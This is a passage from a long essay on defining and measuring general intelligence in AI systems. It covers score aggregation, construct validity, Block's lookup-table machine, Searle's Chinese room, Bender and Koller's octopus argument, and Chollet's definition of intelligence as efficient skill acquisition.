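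The remark can be read charitably as advice to test writers to choose problems that familiar patterns will not solve, so that success rules out reliance on those patterns. This reading preserves the claim of neutrality, but it means that any system that passes good enough tests is reasoning, whatever it does inside, and the remark adds no further requirement. Other entries raise the same difficulty. The researchers include "thought generation", the ability to produce internal thoughts, but concede that it may be impossible to evaluate. They describe attention as focusing limited cognitive resources, which a machine with enough capacity to examine everything at once would have less need to do. Psychologists coined these terms for processes in people, and it is hard to apply them to machines without implying some of the same process. The researchers admit that some aspects of human cognition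 may not matter for machines.

### Adding up a profile

Combining ten scores into one number requires deciding whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Suppose one system scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, while another scores 60 on all ten. The geometric mean in the table below is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores.

| Scores | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
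|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten at 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Nine at 100, one at 1 | 90.1 | 63.1 | 1 |

The mean measures generality as total ability. Ten points count the same wherever they are gained, so the uneven system wins easily. This suits a user who can give the missing tenth of the work to somebody else. The minimum measures generality as the absence of weak spots, so only improvement at the weakest point counts. It suits a job in which every step needs every ability.

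The geometric mean reflects the idea that abilities multiply one another's usefulness. Doubling any score has the same effect on the mean, and a single zero makes the mean zero. This makes it very sensitive to scores near zero. In the last row of the table, raising the tenth ability from 0 to 1 lifts the uneven system's mean from 0 to 63, above its rival's, although users wouldn't notice the difference.

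Hendrycks and colleagues use the mean but warn against relying on it. A system with 90% overall and no long-term memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, they say, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants a stricter total. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

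Here each s is a score and n is the number of abilities. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary mean, and letting it approach 0 gives the geometric mean. Setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down further, and as p approaches negative infinity the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results for p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from an ordinary mean of 58 (one point above the total Hendrycks and colleagues now give) to 24, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7.

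He argues that 24 is more believable because GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. But percentages of such different things need not agree. His figures also depend on the tiny positive number he substitutes for each score of zero. Without that substitution, a single zero would make GPT-5's geometric mean 0 instead of 16, and a different tiny number would give a different result. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from zero to 30% would add only 3 points to its arithmetic mean but lift its geometric mean from 16 to about 55.

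Fourati argues for strictness on the grounds that human abilities depend on one another and that extreme imbalance goes with impairment. But a person deaf from birth would score close to 0 on auditory processing, and a patient who can no longer form new memories would score close to 0 on storage. Although both have an impairment, using the minimum would give them almost no general intelligence, and using the geometric mean would give them none if the low score were exactly 0. That is plainly wrong for the deaf person and doubtful for the patient. Treating every item on the list as essential causes this problem more than the averaging does. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat every item as essential, because whichever average is used, a system needs full marks on everything to reach 100.

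### Are people general?

All these standards assume that people have general intelligence. In December 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun disputed this assumption. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he called the idea of general intelligence senseless on a podcast, because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, which he said is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which he said people are terrible at because they lack the memory to search through many lines of play.

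Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it meets. But he held that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, and so could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought LeCun had drawn the wrong lesson from chess. He was impressed that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the 747.

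Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues set out his side at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They distinguish two reasons for calling people general. An ordinary educated adult can do many different things, and humanity as a whole can train its members for almost any task, from plumbing to mathematics. Both reasons are circular, they argue, because people are bound to seem general if generality is measured by the range of things people do. Evolution made us good at what our survival required, and we can hardly find our way by echo, as bats do. We find walking easy and chess hard, though chess is far easier to program. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by comparison with other people.

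They reject the appeal to Turing machines because real brains have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a minute fraction of all possible problems. They are right that the appeal proves little. A laptop with unlimited memory would also be a universal computer, but nobody infers from this that it is intelligent. Being able to run any program is different from being able to find the one that solves a given problem.

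Their own standard is too severe in the other direction. They draw on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says roughly that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. If every continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 were equally likely, someone who guessed 10 would do no better than someone who guessed 58. But most of those possible problems have no pattern to find, so failing at them is no defect. Every finite system, natural or artificial, covers only a tiny fraction of them. If that makes people specialists, nothing could be general, and the word would be useless. The ordinary meaning of "general" is less demanding. A general practitioner does not do heart surgery, but she can begin to deal with most of the problems her patients bring. A commenter in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, noticed that LeCun himself expects machines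 to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, which is what most people mean by AGI.

A list of human abilities leaves out abilities that people lack, so a test based on it can miss some kinds of breadth. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge this and mention systems that perceive by lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Passing a human-based test is good evidence of breadth, but a system that fails may still have a broad range of abilities that the test doesn't cover.

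Goldfeder and colleagues would judge a system by how fast it learns new tasks instead of comparing it with humans, but their definition still refers to humans. It requires a system that can learn to outdo humans at anything humans can do, and can also learn tasks beyond human ability that have utility. They leave "utility" open, suggesting economic value or social agreement, both of which depend on what people want. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes more generally that nobody can call a system general without specifying the tasks, how often each comes up, what counts as success and what resources the system may use. He argues that "human-level" specifies none of these, because people differ too much in ability, education and access to tools. This fits Leike and Hutter's results about weights, but it does not make every choice of tasks arbitrary. A claim about the problems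 that arise in human life and work is definite enough to test, provided its author states that those are the problems it covers.

### Whether a test means the same thing for a machine

Psychologists call a test construct-valid if it measures what its makers say it measures. A vocabulary test in small print, for example, may measure eyesight. A test can also be valid for one group but not another. An English vocabulary test is a poor measure of reasoning ability in people who are still learning English.

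*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to psychologists' long work on measuring it. Hendrycks and colleagues did use that work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which audits rival definitions of AGI, credits them with specifying a precise comparison group and drawing on a century of test construction. It adds that although nobody devised the underlying theory to judge AI, the choices of how to adapt and weight the tests for machines are recent and need to be disclosed. That century of work supports the tests as measures of people, but there is much less evidence that they measure machines equally well.

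Recalling and rearranging a short list is a good test of working memory in people because most of us can hold only a few items in mind, and how many we can hold is related to how well we reason. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, so the test could not show a difference between them. Hendrycks and colleagues note that GPT-5 is better at handling long documents, and that this improvement appears under reading instead.

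A deeper problem is that factor analysis finds abilities that vary together across people, and abilities may vary differently across machines. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none in storing new memories, a combination that would be astonishing in a student. Some abilities do rise together in AI systems, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies that found many of them closely correlated with the amount of computation used in training. But a common factor among models might then reflect how much training they had, which is not what produces g in people. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, compares g to horsepower, a meaningful quantity that does not explain how a car moves. On that view, even a perfectly valid score for general intelligence would not show what method produced it.

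Another way to check a test is to see whether its scores predict anything else. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared language models' results on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which many researchers treat as a measure of intelligence, with their ratings on LMArena, which reflect the answers people prefer. A model that did better on the puzzles was not necessarily better liked, nor reliably better at practical tasks such as answering questions or extracting names from text. This is a reason not to read too much into a puzzle score, but it is weaker evidence that the puzzles fail to measure intelligence, because people may prefer an answer for its style, and a mismatch between two measures does not show which one is flawed.

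Dhar and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure breadth directly and stop assuming that a single trait of intelligence underlies it. An engineer who wants a robot to play handball, badminton and polo can test it at all three without believing in "athletic intelligence". This example shows that evaluators can measure performance without the assumption, but not that the assumption is false. Chen and colleagues need something like it, because they infer from a good record that general intelligence caused it.

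They also warn against averages that ignore difficulty. Two systems may both succeed on 80% of tasks, with one failing only the hardest fifth and the other only the easiest fifth. People rarely show the second pattern, so intelligence tests often start adults partway up the scale and credit the easier questions automatically. When testing a machine, the tester has to ask the easy questions too.

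## Whether the inner process matters: the lookup table and the Chinese room

Defining general intelligence by results usually works against a bad method, because the method eventually produces a failure. The table of memorised additions, for instance, fails when asked for a sum it lacks. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine that never fails in this way, because it has stored a reply to everything. He used it to defend psychologism, his name for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else.

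### The machine that stores every conversation

Block fixed two problems with the Turing test before attacking it. First, if intelligence simply is passing the test, a clever machine that fails because of a blown fuse counts as unintelligent, and a machine that passes by luck counts as intelligent. Second, human judges may reject an intelligent machine for its mechanical style or accept a stupid one. The chatbot ELIZA, which needed only about two hundred lines of code, so impressed its inventor's secretary that she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Block therefore removed the judge and assumed, for the sake of argument, that somebody could define a "sensible" reply without mentioning intelligence. He then defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

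Because this is a capacity, people who are paralysed or playing dumb still have it. Unlike pain, it seems impossible to fake, because anyone who could keep up the pretence under every possible line of questioning would surely have to be intelligent.

Block's machine keeps up the pretence by using a list of conversations prepared in advance. A large team of programmers starts with every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the number of strings is enormous but finite. The programmers keep only the strings that read as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. (If the first sentence is "Let's see you talk nonsense", nonsense is a sensible reply.) To give the replies a consistent personality, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

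When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the strings that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up. A version that needs less storage uses a tree, with a branch for each thing the judge might say and one reply on each branch.

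McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that the table must also store the timing of every keystroke. A person would need longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so judges could identify a machine that did both at the same speed. He adds that the judges must not compare notes, since they might discover that they had all been talking to the same table.

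The machine satisfies the improved definition, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If a judge laughs at one of its puns, somebody on the team thought of that pun and wrote it into that conversation. Block concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies, not only on its capacity to reply sensibly.

Block extends the argument from conversation to behaviour in general. He imagines a Martian whose eyes work like film cameras and send its brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. At a given resolution, the number of possible pictures is finite, and so is the number of sequences that could occur in an hour. Programmers could in principle list every sequence and store a suitable movement for each. A robot controlled by this table would do whatever an intelligent being would do in every situation, including unfamiliar ones, because the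 table would already contain an entry for each. Legg and Hutter were willing to call such a table intelligent, but Block thinks this consequence refutes the definition that leads to it.

### One process ruled out, none required

Block holds that a machine can be intelligent without thinking as we do. He supports this with another story about Martians, who trade with us and share our journals and films before the psychologists of both planets compare notes and find that the two species think very differently. The difference is like that between two engineering designs for drawing conclusions from English sentences. One applies rules to the English directly. The other first translates each sentence into an artificial language with a clearer logical structure, which takes extra work but allows simpler rules. Even if Martians and humans differ in many such ways, Block argues, it would be "crude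 human chauvinism" to decide that the Martians are not intelligent.

The two stories are consistent because his argument only rules out intelligence in behaviour that comes from a process like the table's. It does not imply that all intelligent behaviour comes from one kind of process, let alone from ours. The argument therefore supports the view that intelligence requires some condition on the process as well as competence, but not the view that the process has to be human-like.

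Block compares the lookup-table machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once, Black against one and White against the other, by copying each opponent's moves onto the other board. The man's brilliant moves are really the grandmasters', just as the machine's intelligence is really its programmers'. One objection is that every programmed machine borrows its intelligence in this way. Block answers that a machine with general means of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, as children do even though their parents produced them. In a footnote he adds that the table's real fault is how elementary its processing is. A table that came together by a cosmic accident would echo nobody, but it would still be unintelligent because it would process information in the same way.

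The table lacks what Block calls "richness" of processing. He suggests that this may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but wishes he could say more. He doesn't need a fuller account to refute a definition. If a definition of life implied that paper clips are alive, we could reject it without having a better one. But the gap is serious for anyone judging an actual machine, because most programs lie somewhere between a table and a person, and Block gives no way to tell how much richness is enough.

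### A table larger than the universe

No one could build the machine, because its tree would need too many branches. At 60 words a minute and five characters a word, two people taking turns type about 18,000 characters in an hour. The tree needs separate branches only for what the judge types, which is about 9,000 characters if the judge types half. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so each extra character from the judge roughly doubles the number of branches. An hour's conversation therefore requires about 2^9,000 branches, or 10^2,700, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

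The idea behind this objection is much older than computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Test* quotes a passage in which Descartes calls reason a "universal instrument", useful in every kind of situation, while a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He thought it was, for all practical purposes, impossible for a machine to have enough parts to act in all the circumstances of life as reason makes us act.

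Block mentions an estimate of 10^1,500 strings and replies that his machine only has to be conceivable, because he is attacking a claim about what "intelligence" means. If someone defines a bachelor as a man who lives alone, we can refute the definition by describing a husband who lives alone, whether or not one exists. Block also suggests that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, in which case the whole table could fit inside a head. He thinks a simpler machine might do as well as people actually do, since people misread questions, get bored and wander off the subject. Such a machine might combine a small set of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's.

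Another objection is that the table works only because the programmers know how long the test will last. Block replies that people have limits too, since few could finish a ninety-year test and nobody could finish a five-hundred-year one. An objector may say that human language ability has no limit in itself and is cut short only by death, boredom and finite memory. Block readily agrees, because this reply separates the language mechanism from memory and motivation, which brings the inner process back into the definition of intelligence.

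The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed an amendment that excludes the table by its size. It defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion, meaning a demand for resources that multiplies with every step of the task. Block replies that the amendment is itself a condition on the process, so anyone who adopts it has accepted psychologism. He adds that some variant of his machine may still qualify if a system only has to put off the explosion for long enough, while human beings may fail to qualify if a system has to avoid it altogether.

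As a defence of a point about meaning, these replies succeed. They don't show that we should doubt a real machine that passes. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block is right in principle and asks whether behaviour can nevertheless reveal that a machine is not using a table. His answer starts from the amount of information that could exist. A table doubles in size with every character it covers, so even an absurdly large store covers only a short conversation:

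| Storage available | Longest conversation covered | Time at 200 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10^80 bits, one for each atom | about 50 words | about 16 seconds |
| 10^120 bits, a limit from the physics of gravity | about 80 words | about 24 seconds |
| 10^200 bits, Shieber's deliberately generous limit | about 140 words | about 40 seconds |
| 10^1,200 bits | about 800 words | about 4 minutes |

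The limit of 10^120 bits also applies to Block's infinitely divisible matter, because it depends on the surface area of a region, not on how finely matter divides. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) later allowed for the time that signals take to cross the store, which cut his generous estimate from about 37 seconds to 27. A store a mile in radius that held a terabit in every cubic centimetre would run out after less than six seconds of conversation.

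Leaving much of the table blank doesn't make it a feasible way to pass the test. A table with replies to only half of all possible conversations is half the size, but allowing conversations to be one character longer cancels that saving. Testers can detect larger gaps by sampling. Shieber supposes that they choose conversations at random and that a machine handles three quarters of them successfully. If the machine could handle no more than half of all possible conversations, the chance of this result would be about 1 in 500 after 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 after 1,000. Repeated success is therefore very strong evidence of a general ability, and that ability can't come from a complete table because the universe is too small to hold one. Shieber notes that this removes Block's objection to the test but doesn't prove that whatever passes is intelligent.

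The weak point in Shieber's argument is the assumption that questions are chosen at random. Human judges ask the kinds of things people usually ask, and a machine needs far fewer resources to prepare for those than for everything. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) borrows Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Block's simple mixture of stored scripts and tricks might survive friendly conversation, but a determined judge who kept changing the subject and building on earlier answers would expose it far sooner. Shieber's result also doesn't rule out a program that memorises a great deal and generalises a little, and finding out how much an actual model does of each takes further investigation.

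The claim that behaviour can never settle the matter therefore goes too far. In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) argues that artificial intelligence needs a change like the one in psychology in the late 1950s, when the field returned to studying mental processes after decades of studying only behaviour. He says that no behavioural test can distinguish a system that reasons from one that has memorised a table. That is true of Block's table, which is complete by definition, but any table that could exist would leave out questions that a tester could find. Konigsberg is more convincing when he points out that we never judge people by behaviour alone. When somebody reports a pain, we also know that she has a nervous system and a childhood like ours. We lack this background with a machine, so evidence about its internal workings is more valuable.

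In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) describes an argument that several writers have made. To explain how a small, fast program could hold any conversation, they argue, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason, much as a mind does. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but declines to endorse it. He notes the odd consequence that two programs with exactly the same behaviour could differ in whether they are conscious or intelligent because one needs exponentially more storage. This is less odd if the difference in size only reflects a difference in how the programs work. A small program cannot store all its answers, so it must work them out, and that process may be what deserves to be called intelligence.

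Aaronson also uses the table to separate two objections to artificial intelligence. Since a finite table could hold any conversation of limited length, a computer program could in principle pass a conversational test of that length. An opponent can accept that a program might pass every test but argue that passing is not enough, or argue that any such program would take an impossible amount of computing power to run or to write. Only the second objection is about what engineers can build, and Aaronson sees little hope of proving it in the foreseeable future.

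### Doubts about whether the table is stupid

Nearly everyone who hears of Block's machine agrees that it is unintelligent. Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), but says that its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, makes it unintelligent. If he is right, the example supports a form of behaviourism.

Some differences in behaviour do appear if we look beyond a single conversation. After an hour the machine runs out of replies. If the same judge comes back the next day and types the same remarks, the tree version repeats itself word for word and has no record of the first visit. It also has no information about anything that happened after the programmers finished. Block answers the last point by saying that a Robinson Crusoe who has missed twenty-five years of news is still intelligent. He could deal with the others by making the table cover a lifetime of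 visits instead of an hour. Whenever a critic finds behaviour that gives the machine away, Block can enlarge the table to correct it. Ben-Yami's claim is therefore hard to defend against the table Block is entitled to imagine, though it is right about every table small enough to build.

McDermott doubts the shared verdict. He thinks people focus on the trivial program that searches the table when they should consider the table as a whole. He also rejects the usual story about the table's origin, in which people act out all the replies. He instead supposes that cognitive scientists one day write a program that models a human mind. Programmers routinely speed up software by computing some results in advance and storing them. Applying such changes automatically and without limit would turn the model into a gigantic table with the same replies. McDermott argues that if the original program was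 intelligent, we cannot simply dismiss the optimised version, which might be the same mind with a shorter lifespan.

This shows that a table is not obviously stupid, since an enormous amount of structure may have gone into its contents. But a change that preserves a program's replies need not preserve its intelligence. If someone works out the multiplication tables and prints them on a card, the card gives the right answers without doing any arithmetic, because the person did it beforehand. Similarly, one could say that a mind was at work while the table was being filled but that none is at work when the judge types. McDermott would have to show that the optimised program still does whatever made the original intelligent, and identical replies alone are not enough to show that.

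### The Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle claims in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a process richer than a lookup might still lack understanding, and he applies this to every computer program.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a room with several batches of Chinese writing and instructions in English for matching some symbols with others. As Erica Lucast describes it, one batch is a story and another is a set of questions about it, but he has no way of knowing that. The symbols he sends out are answers to the questions, and the English instructions are the program. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

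The argument runs as follows:

1. Searle carries out the program and does not understand Chinese.
2. A computer that carries out the same program has nothing relevant to understanding that he lacks.
3. Therefore carrying out a program is not enough for understanding, whatever the program is.

Proponents of the systems reply, the best-known answer, accept that the man understands no Chinese but argue that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the notes he makes as he works. He does the job of a computer's processor, which nobody expected to understand anything on its own. No single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese either. McDermott makes a similar point about the table when he tells us to stop looking at the program that searches it.

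Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. A defender of the systems reply can answer that the man would now contain two sets of abilities with hardly any connection between them. He could correctly answer a question in Chinese about whether the customer in the story ate his hamburger, yet have no idea when asked the same question in English. His sincere report that he doesn't understand Chinese comes from the English-speaking part, so it is poor evidence about the other. Searle thought the idea of a second understanding in the man was absurd, but someone who could do all this from memory would be so unlike anyone we have met that our sense of what is absurd may not be reliable.

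The image of a man with a rule book also makes the work seem much smaller than it is. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each fragment of a word it writes. At one operation a second, the man would need more than 6,000 years to produce the first fragment. We have no everyday intuitions about a process like that. Block, who rejected Searle's general conclusion, reports a warning from the philosopher William Lycan against relying on such intuitions. A person shrunk to the size of a molecule and standing inside someone's brain would see other molecules bouncing about, and might find it absurd that they had anything to do with experience. Block agreed that this example changes how people react to such cases, and concluded that we should find out where an intuition comes from before appealing to it.

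Even if Searle is right, the Chinese room cannot show that a machine will fail at any task, because he stipulates that the answers are perfect. It also doesn't support requiring human-like methods. Searle objects that programs manipulate symbols by their shape, and he extended this objection to a program that reproduced the activity of a Chinese speaker's brain step by step. He held that understanding depends on the causal powers of brains, and that a machine would need equivalent powers to understand. This condition concerns what a machine is made of and what it can physically do, so a computer could follow exactly the same procedure as a human and still not meet it.

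### Competence without comprehension

Some people who reject Searle's argument still distinguish success at tasks from understanding. Shieber illustrates the disagreement with two comparisons. On one view, intelligence is like a cold. A boy can fake a cold to stay home from school because a real cold has a hidden cause, a germ. On the other view, intelligence is like fluency in Italian. It makes no sense to say that someone who has talked for an hour in perfect Italian was faking fluency. Critics of behavioural tests disagree about what corresponds to the germ in intelligence. Searle thinks it is intentionality, the fact that thoughts are about something, whereas Block thinks it is richness of processing.

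Dennett sided with those who count fluency as understanding, but he had a more elaborate account of what understanding is. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) and elsewhere, he drew a lesson from both Darwin and Turing that he called "competence without comprehension". Natural selection produces brilliant designs without understanding anything. Termites build ventilated towers although no termite has a plan. The human clerks who did calculations before electronic computers could follow their instructions without knowing what the calculation was for, and Turing showed that a machine could follow them without knowing what arithmetic is.

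Critics of language models often use the phrase to mean that a model has competence but lacks comprehension. But Dennett also held that comprehension is made of competences and comes in degrees. A child who can recite "seven eights are fifty-six" understands a little more when she can work out the answer by adding. She understands more again when she can use it to find out how many chairs to put in a hall, or notice that 65 must be wrong because the answer has to be even. She never needs an extra ingredient called understanding on top of these abilities.

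This is a functionalist account. Functionalism defines a mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it, how it affects other mental states, and what behaviour it leads to. Unlike the view that only outward behaviour counts, it requires the right internal organisation. A functionalist can therefore agree with Block that the table is unintelligent, on the grounds that it contains no states that play the roles of beliefs or reasoning. McDermott mentions a textbook that uses Block's machine to dismiss the version of functionalism based only on inputs and outputs.

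Dennett's critics say his account leaves out what it is like to understand something. If understanding includes a conscious experience, abilities alone may not be enough for it. But then the requirement is consciousness, which Morris and colleagues left out of their definition. The ability to deal with many kinds of problems does not obviously include consciousness either. Rapaport similarly says that, except possibly for conscious experience, there is no generally accepted argument that any essential part of cognition is beyond computation.

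### Simulation, form and built-in signs

The same disagreement returned in 2026, when Chen and colleagues argued in Nature that language models already have general intelligence. The philosopher Edward Feser objected that simulating intelligence is not the same as having it. Searle had illustrated the general idea by remarking that a computer simulation of a rainstorm does not make anyone wet.

A functionalist can answer that whether a simulation reproduces the real thing depends on what is being simulated. A simulated storm makes no one wet because it contains no water. But a computer that simulates a clerk adding up a bill really does add up the bill, and a simulated chess player makes real chess moves that can beat a real opponent. Adding and chess depend on a pattern of information, which a good simulation contains. The objection therefore needs a separate argument that intelligence is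 more like rain than like arithmetic.

Block offers more detailed cases near the end of his paper. He imagines a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body, a second that uses a theory of your nerve cells, and a third that uses a theory of your psychology. He thought all three were arguably unintelligent, because they would imitate your thinking without thinking your thoughts. But the more of your psychology a simulation reproduces, the harder it is to say what it leaves out. According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that the passage went too far.

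The linguist Emily Bender has a different reason for denying that language models understand. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), she and Alexander Koller distinguished the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which they took to be the relation between the form and what a speaker intends to communicate, usually something outside language. They argued that a system that learns from form alone cannot learn meaning. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, exchanging messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of the messages and starts answering in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander is facing an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never seen a bear or a stick and does not know what the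 words refer to.

The bear example includes a prediction about competence, so part of the argument can be tested. The prediction assumes that the messages contain too little information about the world to support useful advice on a new problem. That is plausible for two islanders' small talk, but much less so for a large part of everything people have written, which includes instructions, measurements, arguments and accounts of what happened when someone tried something. The relations between words in such a record partly reflect the relations between the things they refer to. The experimentally confirmed hypotheses that Chen and colleagues cite would be hard to explain if learning from text could produce only plausible talk, although those cases involved human collaborators and sometimes more than text.

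The remaining claim is that someone could give excellent advice about bears without meaning bears by the word "bear", because nothing has ever connected her with one. A functionalist can reply that most of us have never observed a quark or met Julius Caesar, yet we can talk about them through a chain of other people's words. Whether a machine can join such a chain is a real question in the philosophy of language. If it can't, its words would lack this relation to the world, but its ability to solve problems would be unchanged. Anyone who makes the relation a condition of general intelligence needs a reason other than that people have it.

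Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, challenges the evidence instead. He says that Turing proposed fluent language as a sign of thought, and that engineers have made it a design goal. He argues that using the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it is circular. *The flawed Turing test*, a LessWrong post, makes the point with an imaginary program built to track rats through a city. If that program unexpectedly passed a Turing test, its success would be strong evidence of intelligence, because nobody had designed it for the purpose. The same success would be weaker evidence in a program built to pass.

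This principle is sound, but it gives no reason to ignore the results. The remedy is to set a different test, as one would for a student who had memorised last year's exam. Training a model to write convincing prose weakens the evidence from convincing prose, but it weakens the evidence from a correct proof of a new theorem much less, because a proof can sound right without being valid.

Salvaggio concedes to his opponents that code either runs or it doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. His doubts are about tasks with less clear standards. A model may produce comforting words for a lonely person, but it cannot keep him company, and it cannot have felt a policeman's baton in its back. Some of these tasks can be performed only by a particular kind of being. A brilliant historian who has never been beaten cannot give a victim's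 testimony either, and this does not make her less intelligent. Other tasks, such as judging whether a legal argument is honest as well as persuasive, do require intelligence, but a grader can mistake a fluent answer for a good one. For these tasks, testers need problems that the builders did not train for and a way to check answers that does not depend on how well they read.

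## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

If builders can train a system for any test they know about, a fair test has to contain something they did not prepare it for. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) built this requirement into a definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system learns to do what it could not do before. He argued that skill at a task does not show intelligence, because engineers can produce as much skill as they like by writing their own knowledge into a program or giving it more training data. This is a middle position because it considers how a system acquired its skills, which a definition based purely on results ignores, but doesn't require the system to work as people do.

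One of Chollet's examples is OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions took only days to find reliable ways to beat it. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Chollet compares such systems to a program that stores every situation it has met, together with a suitable action, and responds to each new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited practice data, a program of this kind could master any video game, but its ability to generalise would never improve.

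### The definition and its parts

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", adjusted for priors, experience and generalization difficulty.

The scope is the set of tasks under consideration, each with a value that reflects how much somebody cares about it. Chollet thinks it makes no sense to call a system intelligent without specifying a scope.

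Priors are the relevant information a system has before it starts a task. Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program. He takes the shortest program that performs the task well enough and works out what fraction of it the system's starting state already supplies. Knowledge unrelated to the task adds almost nothing to this fraction.

Chollet defines experience as the relevant information that a system receives while practising, and he counts only information that is new to the system. If a fast learner picks up everything useful in the first ten steps of a hundred-step course, he counts only those ten steps, whereas he counts all hundred for a slow learner that needs them.

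Generalization difficulty measures how far practice falls short of what the test requires. Suppose a system has to label points on a line, and learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The rule "true if above zero" is very short and fits both examples, but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A system that had kept both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. The difficulty is the fraction of an adequate solution that is still missing, given the shortest rule that fits the practice examples and everything in the system's starting state. If that rule already works on the test, the difficulty is zero.

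For each task, the formula multiplies the skill reached by the generalization difficulty and divides by priors plus experience. It weights the result by the task's value, averages over the courses of practice the system might have had, and then averages over all tasks in the scope. A system that reaches the required skill only some of the time gets proportionally less credit.

Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar card game to the same standard, one in 20 games and the other in 2,000. The figures below are invented, and the last column leaves out skill and value because they are equal for both systems.

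| System | Generalization difficulty | Priors | Experience | Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

The two learners would be evenly matched, but the fast one counts as two and a half times as intelligent on this task. The slow learner's experience can exceed 1 because a fact it failed to learn the first time is still new to it the second time. Legg and Hutter's measure also gives fast learners higher scores, since reward accumulates from the first turn, but it doesn't lower the score for built-in knowledge.

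Priors are hard to measure, as a dispute about driving shows. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), LeCun remarked that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, whereas developers have billions of hours of driving data and still no car that can drive itself everywhere. One reader replied that the 17-year-old had had 17 years of training. On Chollet's definition, those years count as priors, along with whatever evolution supplied, so they belong in the denominator with the 20 hours. A language model's training text belongs there too, to the extent that it helps with the task. Nobody can quantify the teenager's priors or the model's. Chollet admits that quantifying prior knowledge in full would generally be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems that start from similar priors.

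### A charge on information, with the procedure left open

Block's lookup table has no intelligence under this definition, because it holds every reply before the conversation starts and never has to generalise. Chollet can therefore exclude the table without defining "richness" of processing, which Block could not do.

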